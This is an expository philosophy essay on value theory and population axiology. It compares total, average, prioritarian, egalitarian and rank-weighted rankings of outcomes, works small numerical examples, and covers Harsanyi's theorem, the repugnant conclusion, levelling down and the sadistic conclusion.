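# Relational value and complete rankings of outcomes

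## What it means to rank outcomes, and what "relational" can mean

Value theory is the branch of ethics that studies what is good and bad, and how good or bad it is. In *Value Theory*, Hurka places it alongside the theory of the right, which classifies actions as right or wrong. Goodness and badness apply to more than actions. If someone suffers in an accident that nobody could have foreseen, something bad has happened even though no one has acted wrongly. "A value theory", which philosophers also call an axiology, is a particular account of which outcomes are better than which others, and why.

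Most moral views need a ranking of outcomes. Consequentialists need it most obviously, because they judge actions by the value of their results. But Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that even people who put firm limits on promoting the good can hardly give it no role, though a few philosophers disagree.

Value theories differ on whether an outcome's goodness depends only on the state each individual is in, or also on the relations between individuals and on whom things are good for. They also differ on whether a value theory must rank every pair of outcomes or may leave some unranked.

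### Outcomes and the lives in them

An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, including everyone who ever lives, from the remote past to the remote future, and how their lives go. An experiencer is any being whose life can go well or badly for it. Much of the literature uses the narrower term "person", but Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prefer "welfare subject" and count other animals as well as humans.

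A well-being level is a number that represents how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. Zero represents a neutral life, and a negative number represents a life worse than neutral. As Greaves notes, writers usually assume that differences between levels are meaningful, so that a rise from 2 to 5 is three times as large as a rise from 4 to 5.

The words "for the one who lives it" specify personal good, which is what is good for a particular experiencer, rather than impersonal good, which is what is good simply, or for the world. Something can be good in one sense but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a villain named John. John's health is good for John, but someone could consistently deny that it is a good thing that John is healthy, or even call it a bad one.

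Three small outcomes will serve as test cases for rival views throughout. In P there are two people, both at level 5. In Q the same two people are at 8 and 2. In R they are both at 5, and a third person, who exists in neither P nor Q, is at 3. Suppose that the three outcomes don't differ in anything else of value, such as how far people get what they deserve.

### "At least as good as"

A ranking of outcomes starts from a single relation, "at least as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) shows how to define other relations from it. A is better than B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. The two are equally good when each is at least as good as the other. The remaining possibility is that neither is at least as good as the other.

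A ranking is transitive when, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. The best-known argument for transitivity concerns preferences. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap and end up with the original stamp and less money. The argument assumes that the collector will pay for every preferred swap, however much the earlier ones cost, and it is about a trader's preferences rather than goodness. Donald Davidson's comparison with length applies more easily to goodness. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be hard to see what measuring length could mean, and "better than" looks similar.

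The standard counterexample is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next. If being equally good is transitive, then the unsweetened cup is as good as the one with 999 grains, which is false for a drinker who dislikes sugar. A defender of transitivity can reply that two cups may differ slightly in value even when nobody can taste the difference.

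A ranking is complete when, for any two outcomes, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. Completeness is different from transitivity, which requires only that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A theory that compared each outcome only with itself would be transitive but far from complete.

Two outcomes are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Such a pair leaves a gap in the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) calls this "weak incomparability", while its entry *Incommensurable Values* calls it "incommensurability" and keeps "incomparable" for the narrower case in which no positive relation holds between the two.

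A gap in a ranking is different from ignorance about it. If P is better than Q but nobody can tell, the ranking has no gap there. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and the main attempt to distinguish them is the small-improvement argument, which depends on whether slightly improving one option would make it better than the other.

### Why a single number leaves no gaps

Suppose a theory assigns each outcome X a real number, V(X), and counts X as at least as good as Y exactly when V(X) is at least as large as V(Y). Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. The ranking is therefore complete. It is also transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive. This holds whatever the number measures, whether total pleasure or the beauty of the landscape. Anyone who ranks outcomes solely by their scores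 on a single scale has accepted completeness, perhaps without noticing.

When there are finitely many outcomes, any complete and transitive ranking can be represented by numbers. If each outcome is assigned the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, those numbers reproduce the ranking. This can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. For example, a rule might rank outcomes by happiness and use beauty only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, the rule ranks every pair of outcomes, but no way of assigning one real number to each outcome reproduces the ranking.

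Someone who believes in gaps can still use numbers, but can infer less from them. One option is to give A a higher number than B whenever A is better, without taking a higher number to show that an outcome is better. Another is to score outcomes separately for, say, happiness and beauty, and to call A better than B only if A does at least as well on both scores and strictly better on one. If one outcome has more happiness and the other has more beauty, then neither is better, and they are not equally good.

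### Intrinsic value and separability

The intrinsic value of a thing is the value it has because of its own features alone. G. E. Moore proposed testing for it by imagining the thing existing entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would be good. Some things that people value for their own sake fail this test. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. If the pen is worth treasuring for its own sake, that is because of its history, and an identical pen without that history would not be. Christine Korsgaard separates "final" value, which a thing has as an end, from value that rests on its own features. Hurka uses "intrinsic" more loosely and lets intrinsic goodness depend on relations, because he holds that any claim in one vocabulary can be translated into the other. The stricter meaning is more useful here because the dispute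 is about whether relations matter.

Whether a feature is relational also depends on whether we are discussing an outcome or the lives in it. The inequality in Q is a feature of Q but not of either life in Q. A theory could therefore count the inequality against Q and still hold that Q's value depends on nothing outside Q. The open question is whether the value of an outcome comes from the lives in it taken one at a time.

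Separability makes that question precise. Suppose there are two groups of people, X and Y, and a third group, Z, whose members would exist at the same welfare levels alongside either one. Tarsney and Thomas call a theory separable if X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Under a separable theory, the people in Z don't affect the comparison, and the contribution of one life does not depend on what other lives there are.

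The simplest separable theory is total utilitarianism, which adds up the levels. If the people in X have levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, then

V(X) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Average utilitarianism divides that sum by n, the number of people.

| Outcome | Well-being levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Q | 8, 2 | 10 | 5 |
| R | 5, 5, 3 | 13 | 4.33 |

The total view and the average view both rank P and Q as equally good. R is better than both on the total view and worse than both on the average view.

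The average view is not separable, as a small change to the example shows. P and R have two people in common, both at 5. If one of them is instead at 0 in both outcomes, P becomes 5 and 0, averaging 2.5, and R becomes 5, 0 and 3, averaging about 2.67. R is now better than P on the average view, although the only change was to the level of someone who fares the same in both. On the total view, R is better by 3 both before and after the change.

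Teruji Thomas has surveyed how separability leads to a family of theories, including total utilitarianism, that add up a contribution from each life. Some subtract a fixed amount for each person before adding. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the badly off, for instance by adding the square roots of the levels. That puts P (about 4.47) above Q (about 4.24) without comparing people with one another.

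### Three meanings of "relational"

In one sense, value is relational when it depends on comparisons between lives. Perhaps it is worse for someone to be at 2 when another person is at 8 than when everyone is at 2. Prioritarianism ranks P above Q but is not relational in this sense, because it gives no weight to the distance between the two people. Average utilitarianism is relational in this sense, since the effect of adding a life at 3 depends on how well the others are doing.

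These comparisons need not include everyone. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) describe a "relational egalitarian" view that penalises inequality only between people in some morally significant relationship, such as trading partners or members of the same political community. The view is not separable, but they find it less strange than average utilitarianism, on which the welfare of ancient Egyptians can affect whether it is good to have a baby today. That seems right, so an objection to one comparative view may not apply to another.

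"Relational" can also mean that value lies in relationships, such as friendship. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods includes mutual affection, love, friendship and cooperation. Friendship usually makes the friends' lives go better, but their well-being levels already include that benefit. On this view, friendship also adds value beyond that benefit, so a version of P in which the two people are friends could be better than one in which they are strangers, even if both people are at 5 in each version. Moore thought it absurd to prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also had love, knowledge, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. Many people will agree, but because the example combines several goods, it does not show that adding love alone would make the second world better.

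Finally, value may be relational because it is always value *for* someone. Richard Kraut and Korsgaard each hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. A related principle about outcomes is the person-affecting restriction, which Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* states roughly as the claim that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for some person. Thornley pairs it with the claim that existing cannot be better for a person than not existing. Together they imply that R is not better than P. The original two people fare the same in both, and existing is not better for the third person than never existing, even though their life is worth living.

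The total view ranks R above P, which its critics on this side dislike. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, quotes the complaint that total utilitarians "deplore the situation where some happiness lacks a person". One response is same-number utilitarianism, which compares totals only between outcomes with equally many people. But the claim that all good is good for someone does not by itself imply this restriction, because one could accept the claim and still add up everyone's goods.

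A theory can accept any one of these ideas and reject the other two. An egalitarian might see no value in friendship beyond its benefits to the friends, but think that lowering the better-off person in Q from 8 to 2 would improve the outcome in one respect, even though it would be better for nobody. A follower of Moore could hold that every friendship adds a fixed amount of impersonal goodness to the world, regardless of how well people's lives compare. And a hedonist could hold that pleasure is the only good, that it is always good for whoever feels it, and that comparisons and friendships have no further value.

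*Neutral and Relative Value* (Cullity 2015) discusses a similar-sounding idea from a different debate, value relative to a particular agent or observer. For example, when a parent's daughter and a stranger's son both find good jobs, the parent has reason to celebrate the daughter's news more. This idea concerns how different people should respond to the same events, and it leaves open what makes one outcome better than another.

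### Relational theories need not have gaps

Whether a view is relational doesn't determine whether its ranking is complete. Average utilitarianism makes value depend on comparisons between lives, but its ranking is complete because it gives every outcome one number. Critical-range utilitarianism is incomplete even though it doesn't make value depend on such comparisons. Tarsney and colleagues describe it as a separable view on which adding people with slightly positive lives makes things neither better nor worse. If the range runs from 0 to 4, the third person in R falls inside it, so R is neither better nor worse than P, and the two are not equally good either. Thornley calls outcomes that such views leave unranked "incommensurable".

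A theory can also be both relational and incomplete. Suppose A is better than B if and only if A has at least as high a total and at least as small a gap between its best-off and worst-off members, and is strictly better on at least one of these counts. The gap is 0 in P, 6 in Q and 2 in R. P is better than Q because it has the same total and less inequality. R is better than Q on both counts. P and R are incomparable because R has the higher total but P is more equal.

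Total utilitarianism need not rank outcomes completely. It can rank them by a single sum only if every life has a precise level of wellbeing. Thomas, David McCarthy and Kalle Mikkola have proved theorems that support a utilitarianism like that of the economist John Harsanyi and are compatible with incompleteness, both in how good outcomes are for each individual and in the overall ranking.

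## The view that goodness lies in each experiencer's own state

The simplest answer to the question about relations, which we can call the intrinsic view, is that everything that makes an outcome good or bad lies within each of the lives it contains, taken separately. We can work out how good P is by assessing the first person's life, then the second's, and combining the results. It makes no difference how the lives compare or whether the two people ever meet.

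### Moore's isolation test

In *The Ideal* (1903), the closing chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore set out a test for intrinsic value, which is to imagine a thing existing entirely by itself. He also used the test to compare the intrinsic value of two things by imagining each alone. He wanted to stop people from confusing what is necessary with what is good in itself. He thought freedom might be necessary for anything very good to exist, but that it had no value of its own.

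The test removes a thing's relations to other things by supposing that it exists alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore was the first to raise this issue clearly. Earlier writers had separated ends from means, but they talked as if a belief could be more valuable because it was true, or a pleasure worse because a bad person was having it. W. D. Ross later sided with Moore, but A. C. Ewing did not.

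Moore (1922) later gave the exact definition in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*. A kind of value is intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and to what degree, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing". A change in a thing's surroundings alone therefore cannot change its intrinsic value, and an exact duplicate has the same intrinsic value even in a universe with different laws of nature. Moore compares intrinsic value to colour. An exact copy of a yellow patch is yellow wherever it is, but if the patch is surrounded by a red ring, a copy elsewhere may not be.

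Moore thought that people who insist that goodness is objective want value to be like yellowness, in that circumstances cannot take it away. His example was the theory that "better" means "favoured in the struggle for existence". This theory makes goodness objective, but under other conditions the better type of human being would become the worse one. Moore thought these people would dislike the theory as much as they dislike subjectivism, and for the same reason. He admitted that he could not explain what kind of necessity ties value to a thing's nature, since it did not seem to be a matter of logic.

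The intrinsic view also needs a claim about which things have value. Without one, a follower of Moore could still count the inequality in Q, because that inequality belongs to Q itself and Moore denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts.

### Pain, and what counts as someone's state

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic evil. Moore was not a hedonist, but he classed being a state of pleasure as an intrinsic property, so hedonism meets his condition. On one version that Hurka describes, pleasures share a felt quality of pleasantness, and people can rank very different pleasures by it, much as they rank sounds of different pitch and timbre by loudness.

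Pain provides the strongest case for this view. A severe burn would hurt just as much if no one else existed, and it seems just as bad that it would hurt. Adding a billion other people, whether comfortable or suffering worse burns, wouldn't change how the pain feels, and it is hard to see how their presence could make it any less bad. Hedonists disagree about how to weigh pain. Bentham and Sidgwick count a pain exactly as much as a pleasure of equal intensity, while others give extra weight to intense pain, so that relieving one person's agony matters more than relieving two people of pains just over half as strong. Even this extra weight depends on the pain's intensity, not on how the sufferer compares with others.

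The example supports the claim that a pain's badness doesn't depend on other people. It gives much less support to the claim that only an experiencer's own states matter, which is the claim that objections to hedonism target. Hurka imagines a man who enjoys believing that his co-workers respect him when they actually ridicule him behind his back. His experiences could be identical to those of a man whose co-workers do respect him, and a hedonist must then say that the two are equally well off. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user the illusion of any activity, extends this to a whole life. Someone who thinks that knowledge or achievement makes a life better already treats a relation as valuable, because both require a match between a mind and the world outside it.

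The intrinsic view has a narrow and a wide form. On the narrow form, only what goes on inside an experiencer can affect that experiencer's well-being level. On the wide form, outside facts may also affect the level, but each experiencer's level contributes to the value of the outcome independently of everyone else's. The deceived man is a problem only for the narrow form. The best-known formal argument in this area supports the wide form.

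### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act over everyone it touches, but he never argued for summing. The missing argument came from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi wrote about preferences. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, restates the axioms in terms of what is better, which fits the present question more closely. They concern lotteries, that is, options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities:

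- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies those axioms too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto axiom.

The axioms of expected utility theory require a ranking to be transitive and complete, and to satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity rules out one thing being infinitely better than another. Independence means that A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and some third option C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in A's place. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that, for any ranking that satisfies these axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that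 one gamble is better than another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.

The proof of Harsanyi's result is short in outline. Write Uᵢ for a lottery's utility for person i, and W for its utility overall. By the Pareto axiom, two lotteries that give every person the same utility are equally good overall, so W depends on the list (U₁, …, Uₙ) and on nothing else. Now toss a fair coin to decide which of two lotteries to run. Each person's utility from this mixture lies halfway between that person's utilities from the two lotteries, and W for the mixture lies halfway between the two values of W. The same goes for a coin with any bias. W must therefore turn every weighted average of lists into the same weighted average of values, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that:

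W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

The axioms can rule out any difference in value between P and Q. Suppose that for each person an even chance of a life at 8 or a life at 2 is exactly as good as a life at 5 for certain. Suppose also that it doesn't matter who gets the 8, so Q and its mirror image are equally good. A coin toss gives the first person 8 and the second 2 on heads, and the reverse on tails. The toss is exactly as good as P for each of them, so by Pareto it is as good as P overall. The result is always Q or its mirror image, so by independence the toss is also exactly as good as Q. P and Q are therefore equally good.

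Someone who thinks P is better will reject one of the argument's premises rather than accept its conclusion. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto axiom for lotteries, because the toss is no worse than P for anyone but is certain to end in inequality. Others doubt that the overall ranking should satisfy independence, because tossing a coin for the 8 seems fairer than handing it to someone. The theorem shows how much egalitarians have to give up, but it won't persuade those who were already willing to give that up.

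Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that if Pareto covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, the weights on people's utilities can have any sign, and that the stronger axiom allows positive weights. The axioms don't make the weights equal. Harsanyi later proposed rescaling people's utilities to equalize the weights, but the theorem's assumptions don't justify that step, and comparing one person's utility with another's requires a further argument.

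Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a different objection, that utilities of this kind record how gambles rank and need not measure well-being. If a guaranteed life at level 5 is better for someone than an even chance of 8 or 2, that person's utility might be the square root of their level. Adding up utilities then gives the prioritarian formula that puts P above Q. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to one exact scale, so there was no definite quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. This disagreement hardly matters for the dispute about relations. Mongin and Pivato observe that the overall ranking is still separable even if Sen's objection succeeds.

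The requirement that everybody use the same probabilities is a more serious problem. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, and agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options, the axioms contradict one another. This is a problem for Harsanyi's version because people's preferences reflect different beliefs. It is probably less of a problem for Greaves's version, because someone judging what is better for each person can use a single set of probabilities throughout.

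### Where completeness comes in

The axioms of expected utility theory require both each person's ranking and the overall ranking to be complete. Neither Pareto nor independence implies completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, keep independence and drop both completeness and continuity. They add the condition that if A is at least as good as B for everyone but one person, for whom the two are incomparable, then A is not at least as good as B overall. For a finite population, the overall ranking is still given by the sum of people's utilities, but each person's utility may now be a list of numbers instead of one.

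In an example adapted from theirs, someone scores bundles of fame and love twice, once with fame counting double and once with love counting double. One unit of fame scores (2/3, 1/3) and one unit of love scores (1/3, 2/3), so neither is better. Two units of fame score (4/3, 2/3), which is higher than one unit of love on the first score and equal on the second, so two units of fame are better than one unit of love. Lists of scores like these can be added across people as easily as single numbers can.

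Pareto alone allows the overall ranking to be complete even when people's own rankings have gaps. In the model used by Kurata and Nakamura (2026) in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, each person has a set of utility functions and ranks one lottery as at least as good as another only when all the functions agree. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had shown that Pareto then makes every overall utility function a weighted sum, with one function from each person. But the overall ranking may use very few of the possible combinations. If it uses just one, it is complete, however undecided everyone is. Kurata and Nakamura add a second axiom, which says that if nobody ranks lottery L as at least as good as lottery M, the overall ranking doesn't either. Every combination then has to appear, as long as all the functions agree that some one outcome is better than some other. Under both axioms,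 if everyone's ranking has exactly the same gaps, the overall ranking has those same gaps.

### Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress

Moore assumed that anything valuable for its own sake must be valuable because of its own features. Korsgaard denied this. As Langton (2007) explains Korsgaard's proposal, intrinsic and extrinsic value are ways in which things have value, while ends and means are ways in which we value them, so we can value something as an end even if its value is extrinsic. Kagan's example of Lincoln's pen seems to be such a case. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, add the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer may value the dress for its own sake, and not as a way of feeling close to her, but only because it was hers, so an identical copy would not be a substitute.

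A follower of Moore can answer that the value belongs to a larger state of affairs, *that a dress of Diana's still exists*, and not to the dress itself. Diana's having owned the dress is internal to that state. In a later version of their paper, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2005) object that this reverses the explanation. They argue that such a state is valuable, if at all, because the dress is.

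Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, defends Moore by attacking the examples. Kagan says that the pen has final value because of its part in emancipation. Tucker replies that this part matters because of the good that emancipation did, so the pen's value derives from the value of something else, which final value is not supposed to do. He concludes that people's attachment to the pen is a case of sentimental value. The argument works well for the pen, but for the dress it needs the extra premise that the dress is valuable because Diana's life and actions were. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not grant this premise, though it would be odd for the dress to matter if her life had not.

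Hurka's view that the strict and loose senses of "intrinsic" are intertranslatable suggests that this disagreement doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes. If two outcomes differ only in that Lincoln's pen burns in the first and survives in the second, Kagan can rank the second higher because the pen has final value. A Moorean can rank it higher by the same amount because it contains the state of affairs *that the pen that signed the Proclamation exists*. Outcomes include the whole of history, so both can take the signing into account, and they need not rank any pair of outcomes differently. They may still disagree about whether to cherish the pen or the fact that it exists.

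But the Moorean reply preserves the principle by counting larger states of affairs as bearers of value, and *that one person is at 8 while another is at 2* is also a state of affairs. If it can be bad in itself, the intrinsic view is false even though Moore's principle is true. The intrinsic view requires everything with basic value to fit within a single experiencer's life, which is a substantive claim that Hurka's translation between definitions does not settle. A hedonist can deny that pens and dresses matter apart from what people feel about them.

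### The repugnant conclusion

The main difficulty for the intrinsic view arises when the number of people varies. Harsanyi's theorem holds the population fixed, so it covers P and Q but not R. Someone could accept the theorem and still rank populations of different sizes by their average level. But if each life contributes according to its own level, regardless of who else exists, it is natural to say the same about additional lives, and the total view then follows with little further argument.

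Derek Parfit called this implication the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Let A contain ten billion people with wonderful lives, at level 100, and let Z contain eleven trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 0.1.

| Outcome | People | Level | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| Z | 11 trillion | 0.1 | 1.1 trillion | about 3.5 trillion |

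The total view ranks Z above A. The prioritarian formula does too, by a far larger margin, because taking square roots shrinks high levels relative to low ones. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because if each life at 0.1 adds some fixed positive amount, enough such lives will exceed any finite total.

One way out is to subtract a fixed amount for each person, though then adding someone with a life worth living can make things worse. Another is to give up continuity, as McCarthy and colleagues allow, and let lives at 100 count for infinitely more than lives at 0.1. This is harder to accept than it sounds, because we can go from 100 to 0.1 in steps of a tenth. If, at every step, enough people at the lower level could make up for any number at the higher one, then by transitivity enough people at 0.1 could make up for everyone in A. So there must be some step at which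 no number of extra people could make up for a drop of a tenth of a point.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion instead. Michael Huemer argues that intuitions about enormous populations are unreliable, because nobody can picture a trillion of anything. This is surely partly right, but the problem also arises with smaller populations. Ten people at 100 each have a total of 1,000, and 10,001 people at 0.1 each have 1,000.1. Many people will still prefer the ten, even though 10,001 people is only a small town, which is not hard to picture.

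Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests in reply that people imagine life in Z as miserable, when by definition it is better than neutral, and that many ordinary lives may not be much better than life in Z. If so, Z would resemble the present world with far more people in it. How repugnant the conclusion is would then depend on where the neutral level falls among actual lives, which nobody has a good way to measure.

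## The view that goodness depends on comparisons between lives

The total view leads to the repugnant conclusion because a life at 0.1 adds the same small amount regardless of how many other people exist or how well off they are. On some other theories, what a life adds depends on how well off the others are, so the same life can improve one outcome and make another worse. Egalitarians compare each person with those who are better off, average utilitarians compare each person with the mean, and rank-weighted theories rank everyone from worst off to best off.

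### Complaints, averages and ranks

Larry Temkin, in the book *Inequality* (1993), describes inequality in terms of the complaints of the worse off. Someone at 2 has a complaint if someone else is at 8, and one natural measure of the complaint is the gap, which is 6. Other measures look only at the gap to the average or to the best-off person. Let C be the sum of the gaps between each person and everyone better off. An egalitarian who also wants people's lives to go well can subtract part of C from the total:

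V = total − k × C/n,

where n is the number of people and k, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much inequality counts. Tarsney and Thomas discuss the same formula in different notation. Q contains one complaint of 6. In R, the person at 3 has a complaint of 2 against each of the others, so C is 4. If k is 0.75, P scores 10, Q scores 7.75 and R scores 12.

Average utilitarianism divides the total by n. Suppose there are N lives with an average of a, and we add one at level w. The new total is Na + w, so the average changes by

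(Na + w)/(N + 1) − a = (w − a)/(N + 1).

Adding a life therefore makes things better exactly when that life is above the existing average. Moving from P to R adds a life at 3 to two lives averaging 5, which lowers the average by 2/3.

Rank-weighted theories multiply each level by a weight that depends on the person's position. The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed a version in 2014 in which each weight is a fixed fraction β of the one before. In simplified form,

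V = w₁ + βw₂ + β²w₃ + …,

where w₁ is the level of the worst-off person, w₂ that of the next worst off, and so on. If β is 0.8, P scores 5 + 4 = 9, Q scores 2 + 6.4 = 8.4, and R scores 3 + 4 + 3.2 = 10.2. This theory avoids the repugnant conclusion, because any number of people at level w are together worth less than w/(1 − β), or 5w in this case.

Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, studies a wider family of theories, which can apply a different function to the level at each rank and then add up the results. One of these theories, described by Theodore Sider in 1991, gives the most weight to the best off among people with positive levels. Sider offered it only as a counterexample to a conjectured impossibility result.

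| Theory | P (5, 5) | Q (8, 2) | R (5, 5, 3) | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, k = 0.75 | 10 | 7.75 | 12 | R, P, Q |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4.33 | P and Q tied, R |
| Asheim and Zuber, β = 0.8 | 9 | 8.4 | 10.2 | R, P, Q |
| Sider, β = 0.8 | 9 | 9.6 | 10.92 | R, Q, P |
| Prioritarian, square roots | 4.47 | 4.24 | 6.20 | R, P, Q |

Prioritarianism gives the same order here as the egalitarian formula, although it is separable. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, shows how to distinguish the two kinds of theory by changing the level of a bystander. Suppose Bob is at 20 and Cat is at 30, and a transfer would leave them at 21 and 28 without affecting Ann, the bystander. If Ann is at 25, the egalitarian formula gives 70 without the transfer and 70.5 with it. If Ann is at 40, it gives 80 without the transfer and 79.5 with it. On this formula, the transfer is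 an improvement only if Ann's level is between the other two. A prioritarian who adds up square roots gets 9.95 for Bob and Cat without the transfer and 9.87 with it, and so rejects the transfer whatever Ann's level.

All the theories in the table are complete, because they give every outcome a number. But leaving a weight unsettled can make the ranking incomplete. At β = 0.6, P scores 8 and R scores 7.8, whereas at β = 0.8, R scores higher. Someone who thinks no value of β in this range is uniquely correct, and who calls one outcome better than another only if it scores higher at every value in the range, will leave P and R unranked.

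### Levelling down

Suppose Ann's welfare is 200 and Bob's is 100, and we lower Ann's to 100. Bob gains nothing. If inequality is bad in itself, the change is still good in one respect, and Parfit thought this absurd. The usual illustration is blinding the sighted so that they are no better off than the blind.

Egalitarians needn't favour such changes overall. The formula gives 262.5 before Ann's loss and 200 after it. Whenever k is no more than 1, lowering the best-off person by one unit reduces the total by one unit and the penalty by less than one. So the dispute is about whether levelling down is good in any respect. Temkin accepts that it is. This concession is less damaging than it sounds, because anyone who believes that inequality is bad in itself already believes that removing it is good in one respect.

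Ingmar Persson, Iwao Hirose and Lara Buchak reply instead that inequality is not a separate bad thing and only affects how much weight each person's well-being gets. For two people, we can rewrite the egalitarian formula as 1.375w₁ + 0.625w₂. Both weights are positive, and the formula no longer has an inequality term that levelling down could reduce. But the scores are the same as before, so the rewriting helps only if there is some independent reason to use those weights.

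Buchak defends a rank-weighted formula by considering how someone would choose between outcomes from behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being anyone in them. A cautious person may reasonably give more weight to the worse possibilities, which leads to the formula. Kowalczyk tests this defence by letting the number of people vary.

The test begins with a principle that rank-weighters should find attractive. If the best-off person fares the same in two outcomes, how those outcomes compare shouldn't depend on whether that person exists, and the same goes for the worst-off person. Removing the best-off person leaves everyone else's rank unchanged, so the ratios between the others' weights must be the same at every population size. Removing the worst-off person moves everyone else one rank closer to the bottom, so the ratio between the first and second weights must equal the ratio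 between the second and third. Each weight is therefore a constant fraction of the one before it, which is Asheim and Zuber's formula.

That formula has effects that concern for equality can't explain. With β at 0.8, one person at 100 scores 100, but two people at 50 score only 90, although neither outcome contains inequality. If two people are at 100, adding a third at 100 raises the score by only 64. The formula also conflicts with the veil of ignorance. It ranks one person at 1 and another at 20 above one at 2 and another at 18, by 17 to 16.4. With four people at each level, the order reverses, with scores of 27.13 and 27.67, even though someone behind the veil has the same chance of each level as before. Kowalczyk concludes that egalitarians should go back to subtracting inequality from the total and face the levelling-down objection directly. That seems right for anyone whose concern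 really is inequality.

### Ancient Egyptians

In 1981, Jeff McMahan raised an objection to average utilitarianism that Parfit later illustrated with ancient Egypt. Suppose a couple could have a child whose well-being would be at level 3. Average utilitarianism implies that the birth makes the world better if the average well-being of everyone else who ever lives is 2, and worse if it is 4. If the Egyptians turn out to have been happier than historians thought, the case for having the child gets weaker, although nothing anyone does now can affect the Egyptians.

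One response is to average over fewer people. Kalle Grill proposed averaging within each generation and adding up the results, so that a new life is compared only with its contemporaries. Tarsney and colleagues answer that being born at the same time doesn't by itself make one life relevant to another. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason than we do to consider the Egyptians of her time, whom she could never reach or hear of. If other species count, parents might also want to avoid a year in which cicadas hatch, so that a well-off child could raise the average of a smaller cohort.

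Grill's view also has a worse problem. Suppose two people at levels 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one person at level 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Now suppose the person at 21 is born in the second period instead, and everyone's level falls by 1. The averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. The same three people exist and each is worse off, but the view ranks the second outcome higher.

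Another response is to apply the average view only to lives that our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who both follow this rule can defeat each other's aims even when they know all the facts. For example, the first person creates either someone at 0, whose life will end before the second person's choice takes effect, or someone at −1, whose life will not. The second person then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

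If the first person creates the life at 0, the second can ignore it and will create the one person at 6, since 6 is a higher average than 5. The first person, who counts both lives, gets an average of 3. If the first person creates the life at −1, the second will create the three people at 5 to bring the average up to 3.5. So the first person creates the worse life, though both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three people at 5.

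Relational egalitarians largely avoid the objection because they count only complaints between people in a suitable relationship. Tarsney and colleagues add that such relationships don't sort people into separate groups, since a chain of them may connect someone today to an ancient Egyptian even though the two have nothing to do with each other. This is a problem for a view that averages within groups, but less so for one that adds up complaints pair by pair, because it can leave out pairs who aren't suitably related.

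Asheim and Zuber's formula limits how much our comparisons depend on the distant past. Kowalczyk notes that people in the distant past drop out of these comparisons if all of them were worse off than everyone alive now or later. An Inca peasant who was better off than some people today would still count. Kowalczyk finds this acceptable, arguing that a person's claim is especially urgent if they are worse off than an Inca peasant.

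### The sadistic conclusion

Suppose ten people each have a welfare level of 10. Adding one person at −10, whose life is worse than neutral, brings the average to 90/11, or about 8.18. Adding a hundred people at 5, whose lives are well worth living, brings it to 600/110, or about 5.45. The average view therefore ranks the first addition above the second. Gustaf Arrhenius gave the name "sadistic conclusion" to the implication that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones.

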